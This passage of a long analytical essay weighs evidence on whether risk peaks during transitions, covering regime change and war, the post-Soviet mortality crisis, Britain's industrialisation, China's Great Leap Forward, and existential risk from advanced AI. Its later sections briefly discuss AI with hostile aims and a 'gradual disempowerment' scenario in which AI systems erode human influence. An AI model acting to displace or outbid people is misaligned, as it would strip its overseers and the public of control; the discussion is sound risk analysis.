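In 2001, Håvard Hegre and colleagues used data on 152 countries from 1816 to 1992 to separate the effect of a country's position on the Polity scale from the effect of how recently its regime had changed. Recent change raised the risk of civil war, but anocracies, which fall between autocracy and democracy, were still the most prone to it after they had had time to settle.

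This is evidence against the strong form of the transition claim, that danger falls once the new order is in place. An anocracy that has lasted for twenty years is no longer in transition in any ordinary sense. Hegre and colleagues also found that anocracies were the least durable regimes, so countries in the middle of the scale are more likely to change again.

James Raymond Vreeland showed in 2008 that the way Polity scores regimes explains part of the link between civil war and anocracy, the middle of the Polity scale. One of the index's categories covers "factional" politics, in which rival groups compete intensely and often violently, and the coding manual mentions civil war as an extreme example. Coders can therefore move a country towards the middle of the scale because it is already in conflict. When Vreeland rebuilt the index without the parts that contained this problem, the link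 no longer held.

The factional category also affects some of the evidence on international war. Mansfield and Snyder counted factional politics as anocratic when they measured regime change by political competition alone, a measure they considered especially close to their theory. But they got similar results from separate measures of how leaders are chosen and what limits leaders face, neither of which includes the factional category.

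Researchers have also tended to assume the shape of the relationship before testing it. They often model the risk as a + bP + cP², where P is the regime's score. This equation can produce only a straight line, a symmetrical hump or a symmetrical bowl. If the danger affects only regimes that score between 0 and 3, the fitted hump will spread it across much of the scale.

In 2018, Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu tested whether regimes between autocracy and democracy are more violent, using a method that does not assume a shape for the relationship between regime type and violence. Their algorithm builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides the data into groups with different levels of violence. They found the most consistent evidence of extra violence in these middle regimes for minor civil conflicts, and no such evidence for government repression. Middle regimes therefore seem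 more prone to some kinds of violence, but not to all.

Moving towards or away from democracy still appears to raise the risk of civil war, separately from the type of regime. In *Democratization and Civil War*, Cederman, Hug and Krebs (2010) used an algorithm to find periods when a country was moving in either direction, instead of comparing regimes at fixed intervals. The start of a move towards democracy strongly increased the risk of civil war, even when their model accounted for regime type. Moves towards autocracy also raised the risk, and did so much more suddenly.

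Cederman and colleagues found the effect of democratisation only in conflicts over who controls the government, not in conflicts over territory. Nationalism would be expected to cause more separatist wars, so it explains this result poorly. The result fits better with the simpler explanation that when the rules for gaining power are changing, groups have more reason to fight over the government before someone else secures it.

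### Causes and small numbers

A link between transitions and war does not show that transitions cause war, because wars and the threat of war also change regimes. A government may offer political rights in return for military service, or cancel elections because it expects an invasion. Mansfield and Snyder reduced this problem by measuring the regime up to the year before the war, but a one-year gap does not help if leaders see the war coming two years ahead.

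The expectation of a transition can cause conflict too. In 1974, hardliners in Greece's military regime feared a return to democracy. They pushed for union with Cyprus, arguing that such an urgent national question justified continued military rule. The resulting crisis came before Greece returned to democracy, so a test that counts only wars after transitions would miss the connection.

Some other event may cause both the transition and the war. An economic crisis can bring down a government and increase competition for resources, and the collapse of an empire can create both new regimes and disputed borders. Researchers can include economic growth or military strength in their models, but they cannot easily measure everything that makes a country's political system collapse. Mansfield and Snyder also compared each country only with itself at other times, and incomplete democratisation was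 still associated with a higher risk of war. This comparison rules out lasting differences between countries, such as location, as the explanation, but not a crisis that occurs in the same years as the transition.

Wars are also rare, which makes unusual combinations of conditions hard to study. If history provided 40 yearly observations of countries with very weak institutions and a recent partial transition, one would expect about one war at the ordinary risk of 2.4 percent a year. At the 11.3 percent that Mansfield and Snyder estimated, one would expect four or five, so the whole effect would be three or four extra wars.

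Chance could produce much of such a difference. Even at the ordinary risk, three or more wars would occur in those 40 observations about 7 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that the wars are independent, but a single conflict often draws in several neighbours. Adding variables to the model does not solve the problem, because it divides the few wars into even smaller groups.

### When a higher risk is not the highest

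Even if Mansfield and Snyder's estimates are right, a settled country can be more likely to enter a war than one in transition. Their model implies that a major power with no change of regime has about an 8 percent chance of entering a war each year, compared with their estimate of 7.1 percent for a smaller country with a central authority score of 3 that has just partly democratised.

The length of exposure also matters. A country at the maximum estimated risk of 11.3 percent a year has a 45 percent chance of entering at least one war within five years. A smaller country with a settled regime and a risk of 2.4 percent a year takes 25 years to reach the same probability.

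The weak form of the transition claim is reasonably well supported for civil wars over control of government. For wars between states, it remains plausible where institutions are very weak, but the evidence does not show that democratisation generally makes such wars more likely. The evidence that moves towards autocracy make them more likely is somewhat stronger, although it also varies with the measure used.

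Mansfield and Snyder advise governments that promote democracy abroad to help build courts, election commissions, independent journalism and a competent civil service before pressing for fully competitive elections. These institutions are worth having in any case, but the claim that building them first prevents war depends on the small number of cases behind the original result. Their own theory also implies that delay is risky, because powerful groups that feel threatened by democracy try to keep its institutions weak. An autocrat who promises to prepare the country for elections may make sure that it is never ready.

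The risk of conflict after a transition depends on the kind of government that results. In almost every model that Bernhard and colleagues tried, two democracies were less likely to come into conflict with each other than other pairs of countries were. A country that becomes a stable democracy among other democracies should therefore be safer. A country that stops halfway to democracy may remain at greater risk of civil conflict long after the transition ends.

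## What economic upheavals cost the people who lived through them

Besides the danger of wars and coups, people in a transition can lose their jobs, their health or their lives when the economy changes faster than the arrangements they depend on. Historians and economists have studied two such cases closely. Eastern European governments dismantled their communist economies within a few years, while the British Industrial Revolution took several generations.

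### How the Soviet economy came apart

Ten of the fifteen countries of the former Soviet Union produced less than half as much in 1996 as in 1989, according to official figures. Some production had only moved into the unofficial economy, but by one estimate that allows for this, output still fell 35 percent between 1989 and 1994. The collapse puzzled economists, because central planning had been so wasteful that ending it should have raised output.

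Blanchard and Kremer (1997) argued in *Disorganization* that old supply chains broke before markets could replace them. Soviet industry had few producers of each good, so a factory often knew of only one supplier for a part and one buyer for its product. Planners had forced these firms to deliver to one another. Once the planners lost that power, each firm had to bargain with partners it could not replace.

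Suppose a mine sells ore to the first of five factories, which work on it in turn, and the fifth sells a finished machine for $100. Nobody outside the chain wants a half-finished machine. Each factory must do its work before it can bargain with the next, and each pair splits the gain equally. If there are no other costs, the fifth factory pays the fourth $50, the fourth pays the third $25, the third pays the second $12.50, and the second pays the first $6.25. The first factory therefore cannot offer the mine more than $6.25 for its ore. If a foreign trader offers $10, the mine sells abroad, all five factories stop, and the value of output falls from $100 to $10.

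Longer chains are more fragile. With ten factories, any outside offer above 20 cents would stop production. A binding contract signed in advance would save the chain, since the factories could promise the mine $20 out of the eventual $100. But Russian courts were weak, and firms had little reason to keep a promise if they were close to bankruptcy or expected their partners to disappear soon.

Fear of departures can wreck a single firm in the same way. In another of Blanchard and Kremer's models, each worker produces 1 unit if all the key workers stay, but only 0.2 if any of them leaves. Each has a private outside offer, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1.01, and must decide whether to take it before knowing what the others will do. Expected output per worker is 0.92 with two key workers but only 0.21 with three, because each worker's doubts about the others make leaving more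 attractive, which gives the others more reason to doubt.

To test the theory, Blanchard and Kremer compared the output of 159 goods in nine countries, mostly between 1992 and 1994. They scored a good as more complex if its industry used many inputs in similar proportions. Output fell by 46 percent on average, and by more for complex goods. *Extending the economics of disorganization* found the same pattern for domestic supply chains in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. However, a typical difference in complexity accounted for only about 3 to 8 percentage points of the fall. The index was crude (it ranked logging as more complex than railway equipment), so it may understate the effect, but broken supply chains were probably only one of several causes.

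Surveys of firms suggest that shortages eased faster in Poland than in Russia. In Poland, the share of firms that said shortages of supplies or workers limited their production fell from 62 percent in October 1989 to 10 percent in April 1990. In Russia, the share of industrial firms short of materials was 46 percent in 1992 and still 22 percent in 1995. Blanchard and Kremer suggested that the difference arose because Polish industry was less specialised and closer to Western suppliers, though they called this speculation.

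### The rise in Russian deaths

Russia's death rate rose by 40 percent between 1990 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell by nearly seven years, to 57.6. Among men aged 35 to 44, death rates rose by 74 percent between 1989 and 1994. Estimates of excess deaths across the former communist countries of Europe differ widely. UNICEF estimated 3.26 million in the 1990s. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, by Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, gives about seven million, and IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* gives ten million. Any such figure depends on an assumption about how many people would have died anyway.

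Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed part of the post-communist rise in deaths on the speed of privatisation in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*. They defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. In countries that did this, the death rate of working-age men rose by 12.8 percent, after controls for falling incomes, price reforms and other differences. Male unemployment also rose steeply, and Stuckler and colleagues proposed it as one of the links between privatisation and the deaths.

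The economist John Earle and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result for the former Soviet Union, the only region where the link had appeared. In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they recoded which countries had carried out mass privatisation, allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect deaths, and let each country have its own long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it.

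Earle also disputed the role of unemployment. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, he described data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism. Privatised firms did not systematically cut jobs, and in Russia they employed slightly more people than similar firms that stayed state-owned.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied under the same title as Earle and Gehlbach's letter. They accused their critics of "data torture" and biologically implausible assumptions, and complained that some had received money from organisations that supported privatisation. The funding does not show which analysis is right. The assumption about timing matters more but is hard to settle, because a man who loses his job can die of alcohol poisoning the same month or of heart disease years later.

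*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problems of comparing whole countries by studying twenty Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them, at least 90 percent of the employer's shares had passed into private hands within two years, compared with less than 50 percent in the other ten. The researchers matched the towns on earlier conditions such as income, health care and death rates, then asked nearly 14,000 residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives. Working-age men in the rapidly privatised towns died at a 13 percent higher rate than those in the other towns.

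The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 to 26 percent, so the true effect could be close to zero. With only twenty towns, some unmeasured difference between the groups might also explain the result. But the study suggests a link that does not depend on layoffs. Large Soviet employers had provided housing, clinics and nurseries, and the local governments that took over these services could not afford to run them properly, so privatisation could have harmed even people who kept their jobs.

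Even a 13 percent effect would explain only a small part of the crisis. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that premature deaths among Russian men rose 68 percent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. Towns that privatised slowly also went through the collapse of the Soviet economy, so comparing them with those that privatised quickly cannot measure how the collapse itself affected mortality.

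### Alcohol, and the countries that escaped

*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) offers a different explanation. In 1985 the Soviet government cut alcohol production, raised prices and banned shops from selling vodka before 2 p.m. on business days. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. It officially ended in 1988, but drinking returned to its old level only in the early 1990s. Some heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive then died, and the death rate returned to its earlier upward trend. The regions that drank most before the campaign had the largest falls in deaths during it and the largest rises afterwards.

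Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues replied in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (2021) that this pattern came mainly from a group of eastern regions with about a fifth of Russia's population. They also pointed to Hungary, which had no anti-alcohol campaign but where men in their late thirties died at a 45 percent higher rate in 1994 than in 1988.

Neither objection is decisive. Azarova and colleagues chose the eastern group partly by checking which regions influenced the result most, and leaving out such regions can weaken a real pattern as well as a false one. Deaths rose in Hungary without a rebound from an alcohol campaign, but male life expectancy there fell by only 1.3 years, so Russia's much larger rise in deaths still needs a further explanation.

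The effects of alcohol and economic collapse are also hard to separate. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how state controls on alcohol disappeared almost overnight and kiosks began to sell cheap drink, just as people faced unemployment, hyperinflation and unpaid wages. The cost of the transition should exclude deaths that the anti-alcohol campaign had only postponed, but include those that followed from the end of alcohol controls, because the old system had collapsed and nothing had replaced it.

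Poland and the Czech Republic went through the 1990s without a comparable crisis. *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* found that their death rates fell fairly steadily while Russia's swung up and down. Neither country had a Gorbachev-style anti-alcohol campaign to rebound from. Polish firms also overcame their shortages within months, and both countries could trade easily with Western Europe.

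Poland is a weak test of the theory that fast privatisation raised death rates, because it freed its prices quickly but privatised its large firms slowly. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts that opponents of the theory often cite Poland anyway, because it carried out rapid "shock therapy". The Czech Republic is a better counterexample, because its government distributed much of the country's industry through vouchers within a few years. Stuckler and colleagues found no significant link between privatisation and deaths where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation, which might explain the Czech case. It would also mean that the danger of fast privatisation depended heavily on the society.

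### Britain's long wait for higher wages

During the British Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent, with no growth between 1800 and 1830. In the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, around the time it ended.

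Allen's explanation is that the new machines made capital scarce. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Capital owners saved and invested much of this income, and once the stock of capital caught up with the technology, wages grew along with output.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputed the size of the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. He recalculated the growth of output per worker as 39 percent and noted that Allen's own price index gives wage growth of 18 percent. Other researchers, including Jane Humphries, Jacob Weisdorf and Gregory Clark, have estimated much faster wage growth. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer their wage data, and Allen also rejected Clark's.

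| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, the index Allen cites | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also found that workers' share of national income did not fall. It was about 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Living standards could still grow slowly because workers did not mainly buy what they made. Cotton cloth and other manufactures became much cheaper, so wages rose more relative to the price of British products than relative to the cost of living. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has treated Allen's figures as a warning about AI, but Crafts concludes that this period is not an example of technology sharply reducing labour's share.

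Britain's population grew three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had earlier in the eighteenth century. Crafts calculates that, if the pattern of previous centuries had held, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Workers may therefore have been much better off than they would have been with the same population and no new industry. But even Gregory Clark's estimate of wage growth is only 0.6 percent a year, so a worker who started in 1780 would have noticed little improvement from one year to the next.

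Some people fared much worse than the averages suggest. The earnings of handloom weavers, who competed directly with machines, fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1820. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in Liverpool, compared with 45 in Surrey. For the average worker, Allen's figures show decades of stagnation followed by large gains, but no fall below the starting point.

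The laws that made industrial life safer came slowly. Parliament limited the working hours of some apprentices in 1802, but nobody enforced the rule properly. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and created paid inspectors. A Public Health Act in 1848 let most towns decide whether to act. Parliament did not impose general sanitary duties until 1875, and it made schooling compulsory throughout England and Wales in 1880.

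These delays were 62, 104 and 109 years if measured from 1771, when Richard Arkwright began his cotton mill at Cromford and Perez's first technological revolution starts. Measuring from 1771 exaggerates the delays, because few people worked in factories at first. Crafts places the steam age after 1830, and from then the delays were 3, 45 and 50 years. Reform did not always help the poor. In 1834, a year after the Factory Act, Parliament made it harder for people without work to get relief.

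### Peaceful transitions and deadly stability

Several rapid transitions were much less dangerous than the strong form of the transition claim implies. Czechoslovakia's communist leaders gave up power within weeks in 1989, and the country split peacefully in two at the start of 1993. After the Second World War, the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than 2 million in two years, while factories switched from weapons to consumer goods. Unemployment in 1946 was only about 4 percent.

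Some of the worst death tolls have occurred under firmly established governments. About nine million soldiers died in the First World War, and most of the great powers that fought it had kept the same form of government for over forty years. The Soviet police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, two decades after the revolution. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under a colonial administration that had ruled for well over a century.

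These examples show that a settled order can be deadly, but not that it is more dangerous per year than a transition, because countries spend far more time under settled governments. Comparing the yearly risks requires defining "transition" in a way that doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happened.

The Great Leap Forward shows how hard it is to define a transition period. Between 1958 and 1962, a famine in China killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people, with many estimates around 30 million. Yet China was settled if judged by its political regime, since the Communist Party had controlled the mainland since 1949 and faced no serious rival.

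In 1958, daily life in China was changing faster than in almost any other society in history. Within a few months, the government moved nearly all peasant households into huge communes, where they gave up private plots and ate in communal kitchens. Officials sent millions of farm workers to make steel. Under pressure to show success, they also reported harvests far above the real ones, and the state collected grain based on these reports. Grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 144 million in 1960, and China kept exporting grain after people had begun to starve.

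Defenders of the transition claim can say that the Great Leap Forward destroyed the old farming system before the new one worked. Critics can answer that only a secure dictatorship could have forced the policy on so many people and silenced those who objected. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and the campaign intensified. Both accounts are partly right, since the upheaval in farming explains much of the fall in output and the regime's security helps explain why the government continued after the fall was obvious.

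The way the famine ended does not fit the five-step argument well, because it shows that a society can sometimes leave a dangerous transition by going back. The danger passed after the government retreated by closing the communal kitchens, restoring private plots and importing grain, not because the communes had learned to feed people.

If "transition" covers any large change that a government imposes, nearly every man-made disaster counts as one, and the claim becomes impossible to disprove. A fair test would first define a transition as a change of regime or economic system, and would also include changes that went well, such as China's farm reforms. Between 1979 and 1983, the same party let farm households work their own land again and sell their surplus. This change was also rapid and affected several hundred million people, and the grain harvest rose by about a third between 1978 and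 1984.

### What made some transitions cheaper

China's industrial reforms also avoided a Soviet-style collapse. Blanchard and Kremer suggest political control was one reason. The Chinese state kept requiring deliveries to its factories while private firms grew up around them, so suppliers could not abandon their old customers. The Russian state, by contrast, could no longer compel deliveries and could not yet enforce contracts. They also note that China's factories were smaller and its supply chains simpler.

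A state strong enough to hold supply chains together can also carry out a disastrous policy, as China's did in 1958. Its leaders did not get honest reports, and no opposition was free to use such reports against them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that India avoided famine on the scale of China's after independence because newspapers and opposition parties could force the government to respond. A strong state therefore makes a transition less harmful mainly when the government can find out that its plan is failing and has a reason to change it.

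Safety nets seem to have mattered as much as the size of the economic shock. Scheiring and colleagues compared towns in Hungary and Russia and linked the loss of industry to male deaths in both countries. Hungary lost more of its industrial jobs, but social and economic policies appear to have limited the harm. In Russian company towns, the employer also supplied the safety net, so people could lose their wages, clinic and nursery together when the firm failed.

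A working model to copy also helps. Polish and Czech lawmakers could borrow from Western European law and had the prospect of joining the European Union. Britain industrialized first, so Parliament had to work out by decades of trial and error what a factory inspector or a sewage authority should do. A model was not enough in Russia, where reformers could read the same Western laws but had too few experienced judges and regulators to apply them.

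Speed alone does not explain which upheavals caused the most hardship. Poland freed its prices fast and recovered quickly, while Russia also moved fast but suffered badly. China's farms changed rapidly twice, once with a famine and once with record harvests. Britain industrialised slowly, yet its poorest workers waited decades to benefit.

Blanchard and Kremer's model supports gradual change only when new opportunities are good enough to draw suppliers away from old firms but not yet good enough to replace what those firms produce. Temporary subsidies can help in that situation. The two economists still advised against them in practice, because protected firms have less reason to adapt, the taxes that fund subsidies burden new businesses, and governments find it hard to stop paying. They also thought it was too late for subsidies in most of the former Soviet Union, where the old production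 networks had already broken up and money could not restore them.

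## Whether danger peaks in the transition, and whether speed helps

Poland could copy Western laws and trade with rich neighbours while it rebuilt its economy. Humanity has no outside help of this kind, and a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to try again. Philosophers define existential risk as the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. The strong form of the transition claim, applied to the whole species, is that this risk is high while people are developing the most powerful technologies and low once they have learned to manage them. Whether people should hurry or slow down depends on the kind of risk they face.

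### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain state and accumulates for as long as that state lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and waiting before making the change does not in itself alter the risk.

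Nuclear weapons brought both a one-time risk and a risk that builds up over time. Before the first test in 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Postponing the test would not have made ignition less likely, though it would have given them longer to check. The danger of nuclear war, by contrast, grows with every year that countries keep missiles ready to launch.

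People therefore have a reason to leave a state of high risk quickly. With a step risk, they have no general reason to hurry or to wait, and delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer.

An EA Forum page argues that most existential risk comes from steps, because natural dangers are mostly state risks and human-made dangers are much larger. This inference is hasty, because some human-made dangers, such as nuclear war, are also state risks. AI could pose both kinds of risk. Training a system more capable than any before it is a step, and each further month of running that system adds state risk.

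### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined that many civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some set limits and survive while others perish. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord dated the start of this period to the first nuclear test and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He considered AI that does not share human goals the largest single danger. He estimated the risk from all natural dangers together at one in 10,000 per century.

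Ord argues that such a high risk cannot last. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Either people will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will end the period. This argument is sound, but it gives no reason to expect that people will reduce the risk in time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He expects humanity's own "rite of passage" to come with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thought such AI might be only one or two years away.

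Amodei lists five dangers: AI systems with hostile aims, people who use AI for mass destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. He believes the odds of overcoming them are good if people act decisively and carefully, and that a "hugely better world" would follow.

Only the last two dangers on his list are clearly transitional, because people may adjust to new kinds of work and to new inventions. Terrorists could misuse powerful AI whenever they can get it, so unless defences improve, this is a state risk that begins with the transition and continues after it.

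### What could keep the risk low

Thorstad, who also doubts that AI progress can run away, argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the importance of the present period depends on how far the risk falls afterwards. For a 20 percent risk this century, the table shows how many centuries humanity would complete on average and how much it would gain from removing this century's risk entirely.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | With no risk this century | Gain |
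|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If the risk never falls, making the present century perfectly safe is worth only one extra century, because the next century would carry the same risk. The gain is enormous only if the later risk is tiny. Even if the risk fell from 20 percent to 1 percent per century, the chance of catastrophe over the following 10,000 years would be 63 percent. Anyone who believes in a time of perils therefore needs to explain why the risk would fall to a very low level and stay there.

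Several possible reasons to expect less danger after the transition are weak. People may become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but nobody has measured wisdom and shown that it is catching up with destructive power. Settlements on other planets would protect the species from an asteroid, but much less from a hostile AI, which could travel there too. A superintelligent AI that served people well might detect and prevent other catastrophes. That would be a real way for risk to fall, but it assumes that the most dangerous step has gone well and that nobody misuses the AI for thousands of years afterwards.

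### Danger without a peak

The danger might also grow slowly and never come down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that plots against people. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. Businesses have to offer things people want and pay people to make them. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

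If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that insists on close human supervision will be slower than one that doesn't. People may stop learning skills that AI is likely to take over, which makes them even easier to replace. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, so political campaigns to protect workers face opponents who grow stronger every year.

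In this future, people might stay rich and lose only their influence, while the economy grows quickly and devotes a growing share of its output to purposes unrelated to them. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Each year could look calm and prosperous, but the danger would lie in the new order itself, which would become harder to reverse as people lost the ability to strike or withhold taxes.

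The argument depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything, and on people not using the power they still have during the transition. Voters could, for instance, tax the owners of AI long before they lost the means to do so. Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in the source of government revenue, although Norway's government still needs its citizens to work.

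Economic statistics so far show little sign of the process. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has been remarkably stable for over a century, and they concede that the idea sounds implausible, since new technology has usually made people better off. They argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, so history does not show what happens to a society that no longer needs human work.

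### What a delay costs

When a step risk and a state risk are both present, waiting prolongs exposure to the state risk. Suppose, for illustration, that developing superintelligent AI carries a one-time risk of 10 percent. Until then, humanity also faces a state risk of 0.2 percent a year from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and the AI would end that risk.

If people take the step now, the chance of survival is 90 percent. If they wait 20 years, they must first survive the wait, which has a probability of 0.998²⁰, or about 96.1 percent. Let p be the step risk after the delay. Waiting is better only if

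0.961 × (1 − p) > 0.90

which requires p to be below about 6.3 percent. The time must therefore remove more than a third of the step risk to be worth the wait. The table gives the same break-even point for other delays and other levels of state risk.

| State risk per year | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.2% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
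| 0.5% | 7.7% | 5.4% | 0.5% | impossible |

The best length of delay depends on how fast the step becomes safer. If research cut the step risk by 5 percent every year and the state risk were 0.2 percent a year, the best delay would be about 19 years. The step risk would then be just under 4 percent, and the total risk, including the wait, would be 7.4 percent, compared with 10 percent if the step were taken immediately. Waiting longer would add more state risk than the step risk it removed.

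A state risk of 0.2 percent a year is fairly pessimistic. It amounts to 18 percent per century, while Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 9 percent. At Ord's rate, a 20-year delay lowers the total risk if it reduces the step risk from 10 percent to below 8.3 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the state risk ends with the step, so the case for hurrying depends on the world being safe afterwards. If the new AI removed only half of the state risk, the 20-year delay would be worthwhile at any step risk below 8.2 percent. If it removed none, any reduction in the step risk would justify waiting.

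### Buying safety with growth

According to a forum *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils is that richer societies will spend more on safety. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner modeled this in 2019, and a later version with Philip Trammell answers some of the objections to it.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world that has no safety policy, where the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk X is the sum of this chance over all future years, and humanity survives indefinitely with probability e^(−X).

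Faster progress reduces the time people spend at each level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which the risk is 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to X, and at double speed it adds 0.05. The risk may rise sooner when technology advances faster, so people alive at the time could easily conclude that speed had made the world more dangerous, even though the total risk had fallen.

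The speed of technological progress makes no difference to long-run survival if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, because a catastrophe will then come sooner or later. The same is true if technology stops advancing while some risk remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would probably end in catastrophe.

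This part of the argument gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. The next part adds a planner, who stands for society and can give up consumption to reduce the danger. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and let x be the share of this that it does consume. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. In the example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology but goes on consuming as much as before therefore halves its risk. A lower x can mean spending on safety, such as detecting new diseases, or bans on dangerous ways of producing things.

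How much consumption the planner gives up for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth 2^(−γ) times as much. In the example γ is 1.5, so the extra dollar keeps about 35 percent of its value. While people are poor, the planner prefers consumption, and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich, another dollar adds little, but they would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, so the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

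The long-run rates of change in the example follow from the published formulas.

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| What society could consume | +2.0% |
| Share that it does consume | −1.2% |
| What it does consume | +0.8% |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | −0.4% |

The simulation starts in 1949 and reaches a risk of 0.1 percent a year in the present. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, during the transition, and then declines slowly, eventually taking about 170 years to halve. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. Because the decline lasts for centuries, more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and most of the risk falls outside the transition.

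In this example, a sudden jump that put technology ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision with the same title, concluded more generally that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

### When the argument for speed fails

The result holds only if γ is above 1. At 1 or below, extra consumption remains so attractive that the planner never gives up enough of it, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Many economic estimates of γ are above 1, but they are based on people's choices about saving and working, not about the survival of the species.

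It also needs β to be larger than α, so that restraint can always more than offset the danger of new technology. This is now the main point of dispute with Thorstad. He objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model treated consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology itself. In the new version, technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection. It does only if a society can always pay to make its inventions safer. If a single laboratory can make a deadly virus cheaply and no amount of spending can stop it, being wealthy does not protect a society. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2019 that a catastrophe might be unavoidable under some conditions.

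Real governments don't behave like the planner either. If the consumed share fell by 1.2 percent a year, society would after a century be consuming only 30 percent of what it could. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate for their purpose, because it omits the costs of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, present spending is far below what the planner would choose.

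Rivalry can keep even a rich society from choosing safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, pointed out that countries develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they already consume. A planner who decides for everyone doesn't have this fear. Faster growth could then give each rival more to spend on weapons without making any of them more willing to stop.

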